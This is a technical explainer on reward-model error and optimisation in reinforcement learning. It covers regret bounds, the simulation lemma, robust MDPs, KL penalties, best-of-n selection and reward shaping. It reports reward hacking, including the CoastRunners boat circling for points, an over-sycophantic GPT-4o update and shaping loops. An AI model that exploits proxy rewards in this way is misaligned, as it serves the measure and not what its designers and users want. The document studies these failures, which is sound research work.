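# How much reward model error an optimised policy can tolerate

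## Reward models, policies and what counts as failure

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. The rule it learns, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is called its policy. Designers can seldom express exactly what they want as a numerical reward, so they train the system on an imperfect substitute, called a proxy reward. They hope that a policy that does well on the proxy will also do well on the true reward, the one they would have used if they could have written it down.

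OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simple case in which that hope failed. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the team assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. Points probably track progress well enough when a player races in the ordinary way, but they were a very poor measure of it in the lagoon, and training led the agent there.

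### Return as an average of reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for every step of delay. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the normalised return of a policy π as

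J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front turns the sum into a weighted average. Many papers leave this factor out, and multiplying their results by 1 − γ converts them. With γ = 0.99, a discounted sum of 50 is a normalised return of 0.5.

The occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the share of time, discounted in the same way, that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Grouping the terms of the return by pair instead of by time step gives

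J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

Return is therefore the average of reward over the occupancy measure. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a boat spends its first step in the harbour and every later step in the lagoon. Its occupancy is 0.1 for the harbour and 0.9 for the lagoon. If the reward is 1 for each step in the lagoon and 0 in the harbour, its return is 0.9.

By the same identity, the proxy return overstates the true return by the average of proxy minus true reward over the policy's occupancy measure. This average changes when the policy changes, even though both reward functions stay fixed.

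A chatbot's answer to a prompt is the one-step case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. The occupancy measure is therefore the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt, and the return is the average reward of the answers. (Laidlaw and colleagues set γ to 0 here, while Lambert reports that implementations set it to 1. The two conventions agree because there is only one action to reward.) Long conversations and agents that use tools require the general case, because an early action affects what the policy sees later.

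### Fitting a reward model and optimising against it

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers learn a reward model from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn such choices into scores, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

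Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point raises a response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88 per cent. The reward model is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces one number. Training minimises the average of −log P over the annotators' choices, so when one response leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose it and 2.13 if not.

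The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The raw distance between a reward model and the true reward therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero and a scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the zero by shifting every reward model's scores so that the base policy (the policy before optimisation) scored 0 on average. For the true reward, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

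Developers optimise against the finished reward model in two main ways. Best-of-n leaves the language model alone: it draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. KL-penalised reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters so as to maximise

J(π, reward model) − β · KL(π ‖ base policy)

where KL, defined below, measures how far the policy has moved and β sets the price of moving. The exact solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer that leads another by 5β gains a factor of about 148 in relative probability. Lambert notes that most implementations still used a KL penalty of this kind in 2026.

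Language models have shown failures similar to the boat race. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". He argues that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if they give too much weight to support relative to accuracy.

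### How far a policy has moved

Both of the usual measures compare the new probability π(y) of each answer with its base probability b(y):

KL divergence = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / b(y) )

Chi-squared divergence = Σ π(y)² / b(y) − 1

With natural logarithms, KL comes out in units called nats. The two measures part company when a policy makes a rare answer common. Take a policy with only two possible answers, A and B:

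| Probability of B before | Probability of B after | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 3.91 | 2,499 |

B starts out a hundred times rarer in the last row than in the row before it. KL rises by 2.3 nats between the two rows, while chi-squared grows by a factor of about a hundred. Chi-squared is also closely tied to coverage, or how well the base policy's output represents what another policy would produce. The coverage coefficient in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) equals chi-squared plus one.

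For best-of-n, both divergences have simple formulas. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. Under the base policy u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of n such draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average logarithm of that density under the new distribution, and since log u then averages −1/n, the result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The same density gives a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists beside the KL formula. At n = 1,000, the KL is about 5.9 nats and the chi-squared is about 499. KL grows so slowly with n that it reaches only about 10 nats at 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues drew.

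*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long used as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. If the base policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which is often the case for long free-form answers but not for one-word answers.

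KL divergence also has limits as a measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning results in a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n does, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods.

### Three standards of failure

Papers on this subject use at least three different tests of whether optimisation has failed, often under the same name of "reward hacking".

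Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its regret, which is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy obtained. They also allow comparison with other strong policies instead of the best one. A policy fails if its regret exceeds a chosen limit. Theorists like this standard because it yields guarantees, but it is hard to check in practice because nobody knows what the best policy is for something like a chatbot.

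Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking relative to the base policy. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. They use this baseline because a designer whose optimised policy does worse than the base policy might as well have skipped the optimisation.

Gao and colleagues define overoptimisation as the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it similarly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the point where true reward peaks the "hacking threshold". They list four ways true reward can change as optimisation proceeds: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a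 rise, and immediate decline.

Their theorem, which covers best-of-n, is too strong as stated, because it allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and again above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward under best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. Best-of-n does have at most one turning point if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

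An invented chatbot example shows how the three standards can give different results. The chatbot's base policy gives an ordinary answer 70 per cent of the time (true reward 0.4), a good answer 29 per cent of the time (0.9), and an empty but impressive answer 1 per cent of the time (0). The reward model gives ordinary and good answers their true rewards, but gives empty ones 1.0. The best policy always gives good answers and earns a true reward of 0.9. The limit on regret is set at 0.20.

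| n | Proxy return | True return | Regret | Regret within limit? | At or above base policy? | Not past the peak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.26 | no | yes | yes |
| 9 (peak) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.14 | yes | yes | no |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.25 | no | yes | no |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.57 | no | no | no |

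At n = 16 the policy is past its peak, but it is still clearly better than the base policy and its regret is acceptable. At n = 2 the policy has not started to decline, but its regret is too high because there has been too little optimisation. A policy can also end up worse than its base and still have low regret if the base is good enough. For example, a policy that starts at 0.88 and falls to 0.80 has a regret of only 0.10.

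Experiments also show that a policy can meet one standard of success and fall short of another. In a pandemic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a flawed proxy while holding them close to a base policy. The best of these reached a median true reward of −10.24, against −12.26 for the base policy, so it met their standard of improving on the base policy. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65, so the best proxy-trained policy achieved about a fifth of the available improvement.

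Win rates can also mislead when the reward model used to select responses also scores the comparisons. By this measure, best-of-n can beat the base policy in up to n/(n + 1) of comparisons, or 99 per cent at n = 100. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that such a win rate can approach 100 per cent while regret grows.

### What "error" means

The invented reward model's error can be measured in several ways, all of them correct. Its largest error is 1.0, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the base policy, its average error is 0.01 and its correlation with the true reward is 0.91. It ranks 95 per cent of pairs correctly when the two answers differ in kind.

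Work on robust decision-making often assumes a limit on the largest error. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, and they use correlation instead. Huang and colleagues use the average squared error under the base policy, but concede that it may not be the tightest choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model need only put answers in the right order. This is true for best-of-n, which uses only the order, but not for KL-penalised training, where the size of each score determines how much probability an answer gains.

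The averages also depend on which policy produces the answers. At n = 100 the invented chatbot gives the empty answer 63 per cent of the time, so the same reward model's average error rises from 0.01 under the base policy to 0.63 under the optimised one. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes how optimisation generally concentrates on answers whose error is large and positive.

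The direction of the error matters just as much. If the odd 1 per cent of answers were instead brilliant, with a true reward of 1.0, and the reward model scored them 0, the largest and average errors would be the same as before. But best-of-n would improve steadily towards 0.9, never fall below the base policy, and end with a regret of 0.10. A policy can therefore tolerate "1 per cent error" in this reward model but not in the earlier one.

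## When the error is bounded at every state and action

The strictest assumption about a proxy reward is that its error is at most ε at every state-action pair, including pairs that no policy is likely to visit. For example, a proxy that rounds the true reward to the nearest tenth has ε = 0.05. Under this assumption, even full optimisation is fairly safe, because the policy with the highest proxy return falls short of the best policy by at most 2ε of true reward per step.

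### Where the 2ε comes from

Let R be the true reward, R̂ the proxy, π* the policy with the highest true return, and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy return. The regret is J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R). Adding and subtracting each policy's proxy return splits the regret into three differences:

| Difference | What it measures | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| J(π*, R) − J(π*, R̂) | underrating of the best policy | ε |
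| J(π*, R̂) − J(π̂, R̂) | lead of the best policy on the proxy | 0 |
| J(π̂, R̂) − J(π̂, R) | overrating of the trained policy | ε |

The policy π̂ has the highest proxy return, so the best policy's proxy return cannot exceed it. The proxy's underrating of the best policy and its overrating of π̂ are both averages of the reward error over the respective policy's occupancy measure, so each is at most ε. The regret is therefore at most 2ε per step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) as a discounted total. With γ = 0.99 and the rounding proxy, the loss is at most 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible total is 100.

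Real training rarely finds the policy with the highest proxy return. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* show that if the trained policy falls short of the highest proxy return by δ, the regret is at most 2ε + δ. Similarly, a KL penalty with coefficient β adds at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the base policy. If the best policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives 1 per cent of the time, this divergence is 4.6 nats, so a β of 0.01 adds at most 0.046 to the regret.

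The factor of 2 is the best possible without further assumptions. If two actions have true rewards of 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, and a proxy gives both of them 0.5, its error on each is ε. The trained policy may then take the worse action and lose 2ε. If the same choice comes up at every step, it can lose that much each time. The rounding proxy comes close to this loss when the two actions are worth 0.549 and 0.451.

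The loss is zero, however, if the best policy's true return is more than 2ε above that of every other deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). The proxy can lower the best policy's return by at most ε and raise another policy's by at most ε, so the best policy still has the highest proxy return. This also holds against randomised policies, because their returns are weighted averages of deterministic policies' returns. The condition is hard to meet in long tasks, where two policies may differ only in a state that takes up 1 per cent of the time. Their returns then differ by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so choosing the wrong one of the two loses at most 0.01.

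The same argument covers the other two standards of failure. A policy's true gain over the base policy is at least its proxy gain minus 2ε, so a proxy gain of more than 2ε guarantees a real improvement. If the proxy return keeps rising during training, overoptimisation can still lower the true return, but never to more than 2ε below an earlier peak.

### The simulation lemma

The reward half of this argument is part of an older result about learned models of an environment. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, designed an algorithm that builds a model of an unfamiliar environment as it explores, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be for planning. Their simulation lemma shows that if every reward and transition probability in the model is within α of its true value, and α is small enough, then every policy's return in the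 model is close to its return in the real environment.

For the returns over T steps to agree within a tolerance τ, the lemma requires α to be very small, of the order of (τ/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return over T steps. Almost all of this strictness is due to the transitions. In the proof, the reward error adds only α to the average reward per step, or at most Tα to a discounted sum over T steps. The square appears because a small absolute error can change a rare transition's probability by a large factor, so Kearns and Singh had to bound the paths that use rare transitions separately.

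*Approximate Planning* gives an exact identity that separates the two kinds of error. In normalised form, a policy's return in the model minus its return in the real environment equals the average, over the policy's occupancy measure in the model, of

(R̂ − R) + γ · (expected V after the model's transition − expected V after the real transition)

where V is the total discounted reward that the policy would go on to collect in the real environment. An error in the reward at one step affects only that step. An error in the transition puts the policy in the wrong state, which affects everything it collects from then on, and that can be worth up to 1/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, this leads to the usual form of the lemma:

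gap in return per step ≤ ε_R + γ·ε_T / (2(1 − γ))

Here ε_R is the largest reward error, and ε_T is the largest total absolute difference between the model's and the environment's next-state probabilities. The model therefore misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability at any state and action. In discounted totals, the reward error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and the transition error by 1/(1 − γ)².

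Some statements of the lemma obscure this difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) takes the rewards as known and multiplies the transition error by γ/(1 − γ)². *Approximate Planning* derives a simpler bound from its identity, multiplying the larger of the two errors by 1/(1 − γ)². If only the proxy's rewards are wrong, that bound is 100 times too large at γ = 0.99.

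Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the transition term was also too large. The standard proof allows the model to misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They tracked the overlap between the two state distributions instead, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. Their bound, in normalised form, is

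gap in return per step ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

A two-state example shows that this is the best possible. In the real environment, one state pays 1 forever and the other pays 0 forever. The model underrates the good state by ε_R and wrongly includes a probability of ε_T/2, at each step, of slipping from the good state into the bad one. The gap then equals the bound exactly. Setting ε_T to 0 leaves a gap of ε_R, so the reward part of the original lemma was already tight. The following losses are for γ = 0.99, with only one kind of error present at a time:

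| Size of the error | Reward error | Transition error, original lemma | Transition error, tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 4.95 | 0.83 |

These figures are for one fixed policy in two environments. For a policy optimised in the model, Lobel and Parr double them, by the same splitting argument as above. If a developer trains a chatbot on real prompts, or a robot in the real world, there is no transition error and only the reward column applies. If the policy is trained in a learned simulator, transition error can easily be a bigger problem than reward error.

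### Errors in values instead of rewards

A similar-looking bound applies to value functions, which estimate the total discounted reward obtainable from each state. Suppose an estimate is within ε of the optimal value at every state, and an agent always takes the action that looks best by that estimate. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) shows that the agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward. If its rewards are also wrong by up to α, the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ).

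The value error and the reward error in this formula are on very different scales. With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, values can be as high as 100. A value error of 1 per cent of that range is an ε of 1, and the formula then allows a loss of 198, although the largest possible loss is 100. An error of 1 per cent in the rewards causes a loss of at most 2. The agent uses the value estimate at every step, so an error in a long-run total can mislead it repeatedly.

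Analysing a reward error through its effect on values gives an unnecessarily loose bound. A reward error of α can shift the optimal values by α/(1 − γ), and substituting that into Singh and Yee's formula gives 2α/(1 − γ)², whereas the direct argument gives 2α/(1 − γ).

Designers can check a value estimate for errors if they know the rewards and transitions. They update the estimate once more by looking one step ahead, and if the largest change is δ, the estimate is within δ/(1 − γ) of the true values. A reward model can't be checked this way, because nothing else in the problem determines what the reward should have been.

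Singh and Yee also warn that a policy with a small loss in discounted return may not be close to success. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1, once, by reaching a goal after 100 steps, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal gives a normalised return of only 0.0037. Now let the proxy overrate idling at the start by 0.002 and underrate every step after setting out by 0.002, including arrival and every later step. Idling has a proxy return of 0.002 and the journey has 0.0017, so the trained agent never sets out. Its regret is within the 2ε limit of 0.004, but it fails the task completely. The error has to be small compared with the returns the agent can earn, which can be far smaller than the largest single reward when rewards are rare.

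### Overrating and underrating

The proof of the 2ε bound does not need the error to be small everywhere. It is enough that the proxy does not underrate much where the best policy spends its time and does not overrate much where the trained policy spends its time:

regret ≤ (average of R − R̂ over the best policy's occupancy) + (average of R̂ − R over the trained policy's occupancy)

Underrating a bad answer by any amount does no harm, since the best policy never gives it. The invented chatbot from the previous section shows what happens with the other kinds of error. In one version the reward model gave an empty answer 1.0 instead of 0, and in the other it gave a brilliant answer 0 instead of 1.0. Good answers, worth 0.9, had the right score in both. Under full optimisation the regret breaks down as follows:

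| Error | Underrating of the best policy | Lead of the best policy on the proxy | Overrating of the trained policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answers overrated | 0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Brilliant answers underrated | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The two errors are equally large, but the overestimate does nine times as much harm as the underestimate. If the reward model underrates the best answer, the policy chooses the best of the answers that still score highly, whereas if it overrates an answer, the policy may choose the worst one.

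If the proxy never overrates anything, the trained policy's true return is at least its proxy return, which is at least the proxy return of any other policy. So if the proxy is also accurate on the base policy's behaviour, optimisation cannot leave the policy worse than it started. Designers who know little about some region of behaviour should therefore assign it low rewards. Kearns and Singh's algorithm does this by treating all the states it has not yet visited often enough as a single dead end with a reward of 0, the lowest possible. The return of any policy in this partial model is then never higher than its return in the real environment. A policy chosen this cautiously may miss something good, so the algorithm also deliberately explores the unknown states.

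The trained policy can be compared with any policy, not only the best one, and it helps to choose one whose behaviour people can inspect. For instance, designers can ask people to rate a sample of the base policy's answers and measure how far the reward model underrates them. How far the reward model overrates the trained policy's answers is harder to measure in advance, because it depends on which answers that policy learns to give.

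### When the total error is limited

Assuming an error of ε at every state-action pair is pessimistic. An alternative is to assume that the proxy's total error is limited, usually as measured by the L_p norm. For finite p, this is the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute errors, raised to the power 1/p. It is therefore the sum of the absolute errors when p = 1 and the square root of the sum of squared errors when p = 2. For p = ∞, the norm is the largest absolute error.

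In a reward-robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the true reward lies in some set around the proxy, and judges each policy by its worst return over that set. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, worked out this worst case for every reward function within an L_p distance of α from the proxy. Their occupancy measures add up to 1/(1 − γ). In normalised form, the result is

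worst true return of π = J(π, R̂) − α · ‖μ_π‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The worst-case loss is therefore α times the L_q norm of the policy's occupancy measure.

The proof takes two steps. The true return minus the proxy return is the sum of μ_π(s, a) · (R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)) over all pairs. Hölder's inequality states that such a sum of products is never larger in size than the L_q norm of one factor times the L_p norm of the other, so the loss is at most ‖μ_π‖_q · α. It remains to find a reward function that reaches this limit. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, lower the reward at each pair by

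α · (μ_π(s, a) / ‖μ_π‖_q)^(q−1)

These reductions have an L_p norm of exactly α, and their average over the policy's occupancy measure is exactly α‖μ_π‖_q. The worst reductions are simpler for p = 1 and p = ∞, as the table below shows. It compares two policies for α = 0.1, one that spends all its time on a single state-action pair and one that divides its time evenly among 100 pairs.

| Limit on the error | Norm of the occupancy measure | Where the error does most harm | Loss, one pair | Loss, 100 pairs |
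|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | sum of the shares (always 1) | equally everywhere | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p = 2 | root of the summed squares of the shares | in proportion to the time spent | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| p = 1 | largest share | on the most visited pair | 0.1 | 0.001 |

With p = ∞, the error is bounded at every state and action, and the worst-case loss is the same for every policy. Planning for the worst case then doesn't change which policy is chosen, because the policy with the highest proxy return also has the highest guaranteed return. With p = 1 or p = 2, a policy that spreads its time over more states and actions is safer, because a limited amount of error cannot be large at all of them.

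But the three rows make different assumptions, even though α is 0.1 in each. If the proxy is wrong by 0.1 at each of the 100 pairs, its error is 0.1 in the L_∞ norm, 1.0 in the L_2 norm and 10 in the L_1 norm. With these values of α, the formula gives the spread-out policy a loss of 0.1 in every row, so spreading helps only if the errors are confined to a few pairs.

The formula is for a fixed policy, but the same inequality limits the regret of an optimised policy to α times the L_q norm of μ_π* − μ_π̂, the difference between the two occupancy measures. If the best policy stays on one state-action pair and the trained policy stays on another, the limit is 2α for p = ∞, about 1.41α for p = 2, and α for p = 1. The limit is smallest for p = 1 because the errors that underrate the best policy and overrate the trained one can then add up to at most α.

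The plain L_2 norm is of little use for a language model, because there are so many possible answers that small errors add up to a very large total. Gadot and colleagues extend their result to norms that weight each state-action pair. A pair with zero weight can have an unlimited error, so the worst case is infinitely bad if the policy ever visits that pair. If the weights are the base policy's own probabilities and p = 2, the norm in the formula becomes the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and α becomes a limit on the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error).

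### Separate and shared error budgets

Most work on robust decision processes uses rectangular sets, in which each state, or each state-action pair, has an error budget of its own. In a coupled set, all the states draw on one budget. A limit on the L_2 norm over all pairs is coupled, because if the proxy uses up the whole limit at one pair, it must be exactly right everywhere else. The penalties that Gadot and colleagues list for the different sets are, in normalised form:

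| Error budget | Worst-case loss of a policy |
|---|---|
| separate for each state-action pair | average budget over the pairs it visits |
| separate for each state | average, over the states it visits, of the budget times ‖π_s‖_q |
| one shared budget α | α · ‖μ_π‖_q |

Here π_s is the policy's distribution over actions in state s. Suppose a policy visits 100 states equally often and always takes the same action in each. With p = 2, it can lose 0.1 if each state has a separate error budget of 0.1, but only 0.01 if all the states share a budget of 0.1. If the errors share a budget, the rectangular analysis therefore overstates the possible loss tenfold, and the planner may reject a good policy unnecessarily. Gadot and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that becomes too cautious to approach its destination.

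Rectangular sets are popular because they make computation easy. The standard method, robust dynamic programming, works through the states one at a time and picks the worst reward for each, without tracking how much error it has already assigned to other states. Gadot and colleagues proved that when a planner applies this method to a coupled set, it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the coupled one. This introduces the extra caution even if the designer specified the correct set. They instead compute the occupancy measure, subtract the penalty directly, and then improve the policy by gradient steps.

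They first tested this on a small random problem in which the reward errors were correlated across states. They drew 1,000 test rewards and averaged the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The coupled method did better than the rectangular one and was less sensitive to a wrong guess of α. They then trained agents on two simulated control tasks, Mountain Car and a four-legged "Ant", with a penalty zone whose extent changed between training and testing. When the change was large, their method beat both ordinary training and training on randomly varied rewards, even though the latter saw several versions of the reward. This is encouraging, but a change in the extent of a penalty zone is a much simpler error than those of a learned reward model.

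### Robustness and regularisation

The worst-case formula also gives an objective for training. The worst true return is the proxy return minus a penalty that depends on the policy, so maximising the worst case is the same as maximising a penalised proxy return. Machine learning researchers call such penalties regularisation, and often add them only to make training more stable. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that maximising the worst case is equivalent to regularisation when each state has its own set of possible rewards. The penalty at a state is the largest drop in expected reward that its set allows. If the set is an L_2 ball of radius α, the penalty is α‖π_s‖.

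This penalty is α for a policy that always takes the same action and α/√k for one that chooses evenly among k actions, so it favours randomising. Suppose two actions have proxy rewards of 0.50 and 0.45, with α = 0.1. Always taking the first action guarantees a true return of 0.40. Taking it 69 per cent of the time, and the second otherwise, raises the guarantee slightly to 0.409, the highest available.

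*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the same work, also derives the sets that correspond to several standard penalties. In the set for a KL penalty with coefficient β, the proxy can overrate an answer y by up to β · log(π(y)/b(y)), where π is the trained policy and b is the base policy. If β is 0.1 and training raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the proxy can overrate that answer by up to 0.39.

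This set gives KL-penalised training much weaker protection against reward error than a ball around the proxy does. The set depends on the policy, as Derman and colleagues point out, so it does not describe a fixed belief about how wrong the reward model is. It also guarantees almost nothing at the end of training. The optimal policy multiplies each base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales, so the allowance for error in each answer's score equals that score minus a constant c. Subtracting the allowance from the score leaves c for every answer. The policy is therefore guaranteed to earn at least c only if every answer is worth at least c, which would be true of any policy. A useful guarantee for the KL penalty needs a separate assumption about how often the base policy produces badly overrated answers.

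The equivalence extends to uncertain transitions, but the penalty then depends on the value function as well as the policy. As in the simulation lemma, an uncertain transition affects everything that follows, not just one step as an uncertain reward does.

### Whether learned reward models meet the bound

The main objection to the 2ε bound is that learned reward models rarely satisfy its assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a small problem with a known list of states and actions. If people's ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 ratings are enough to estimate its average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and a designer could collect that many for each of a few hundred possible answers. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens each. Annotators see a negligible fraction of these,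 so the reward model has to generalise to the rest.

Comparisons also reveal little about the size of a large difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that leads by 5 points loses about 1 comparison in 150, and an answer that leads by 10 points loses about 1 in 22,000. Annotators would have to compare the same two answers hundreds of times to tell these cases apart. A reward model can therefore fit its training data very well and still be wrong by several points.

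A single large error can make the bound uninformative. The invented chatbot's reward model was exactly right on 99 per cent of the base policy's answers, but its largest error was 1.0, so the bound allowed a regret of 2.0 on a scale whose maximum is 1.

Testing on samples cannot establish a limit on the error for every answer. Suppose a developer checks the reward model's scores on 10,000 answers from the base policy and finds no serious error. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 answers in 10,000 are badly misscored. But if the true rate is 3 in 10,000 and the reward model scores those answers above all others, best-of-n with n = 10,000 will pick one of them 95 per cent of the time. The test limits the average error on the base policy's answers, which is a much weaker condition than a limit on every answer.

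## Errors that do not matter, and the angle between two reward functions

A reward model can be wrong by a large amount at every state and action without costing any true reward. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the proxy is 2R + 100. Its largest error is 101, so the 2ε bound allows a regret of 202. But each policy's proxy return is exactly twice its true return plus 100, so the proxy ranks all policies correctly, and full optimisation finds the best one. A useful measure of error has to leave out whatever cannot change the ranking of policies. (Rescaling does matter under a KL penalty, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.)

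### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

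F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) tends to zero as T grows. Every policy's normalised return therefore changes by the same amount, −(1 − γ) times the average potential of the starting state, so no policy's regret changes. With potentials between 0 and 1,000, the reward for a single step can be wrong by 1,000 without changing any policy's regret. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ).

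Extra rewards of other forms can ruin a policy. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. In the slides' simplified, undiscounted version, each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses an extra 3, and the two steps total −2, just as they would without the bonus.

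A loop can still collect positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With γ = 0.99, an agent that waits in a state of potential −10 gets 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. But every other policy that starts there gets the same total, so waiting brings no advantage.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so designers need to know more about the environment before they can call such a reward harmless.

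The cancellation depends on how episodes end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in finite episodes every terminal state must have a potential of zero. If a time limit cuts the episode short, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, a problem that *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses for navigation tasks. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 100 steps and a final potential of 10, this term gives the agent a discounted reward of 3.7 for where it is when time runs out. Even a constant bonus per step does harm if the agent can decide when the episode ends. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that reward functions written by language models may contain repeated bonuses that favour longer episodes.

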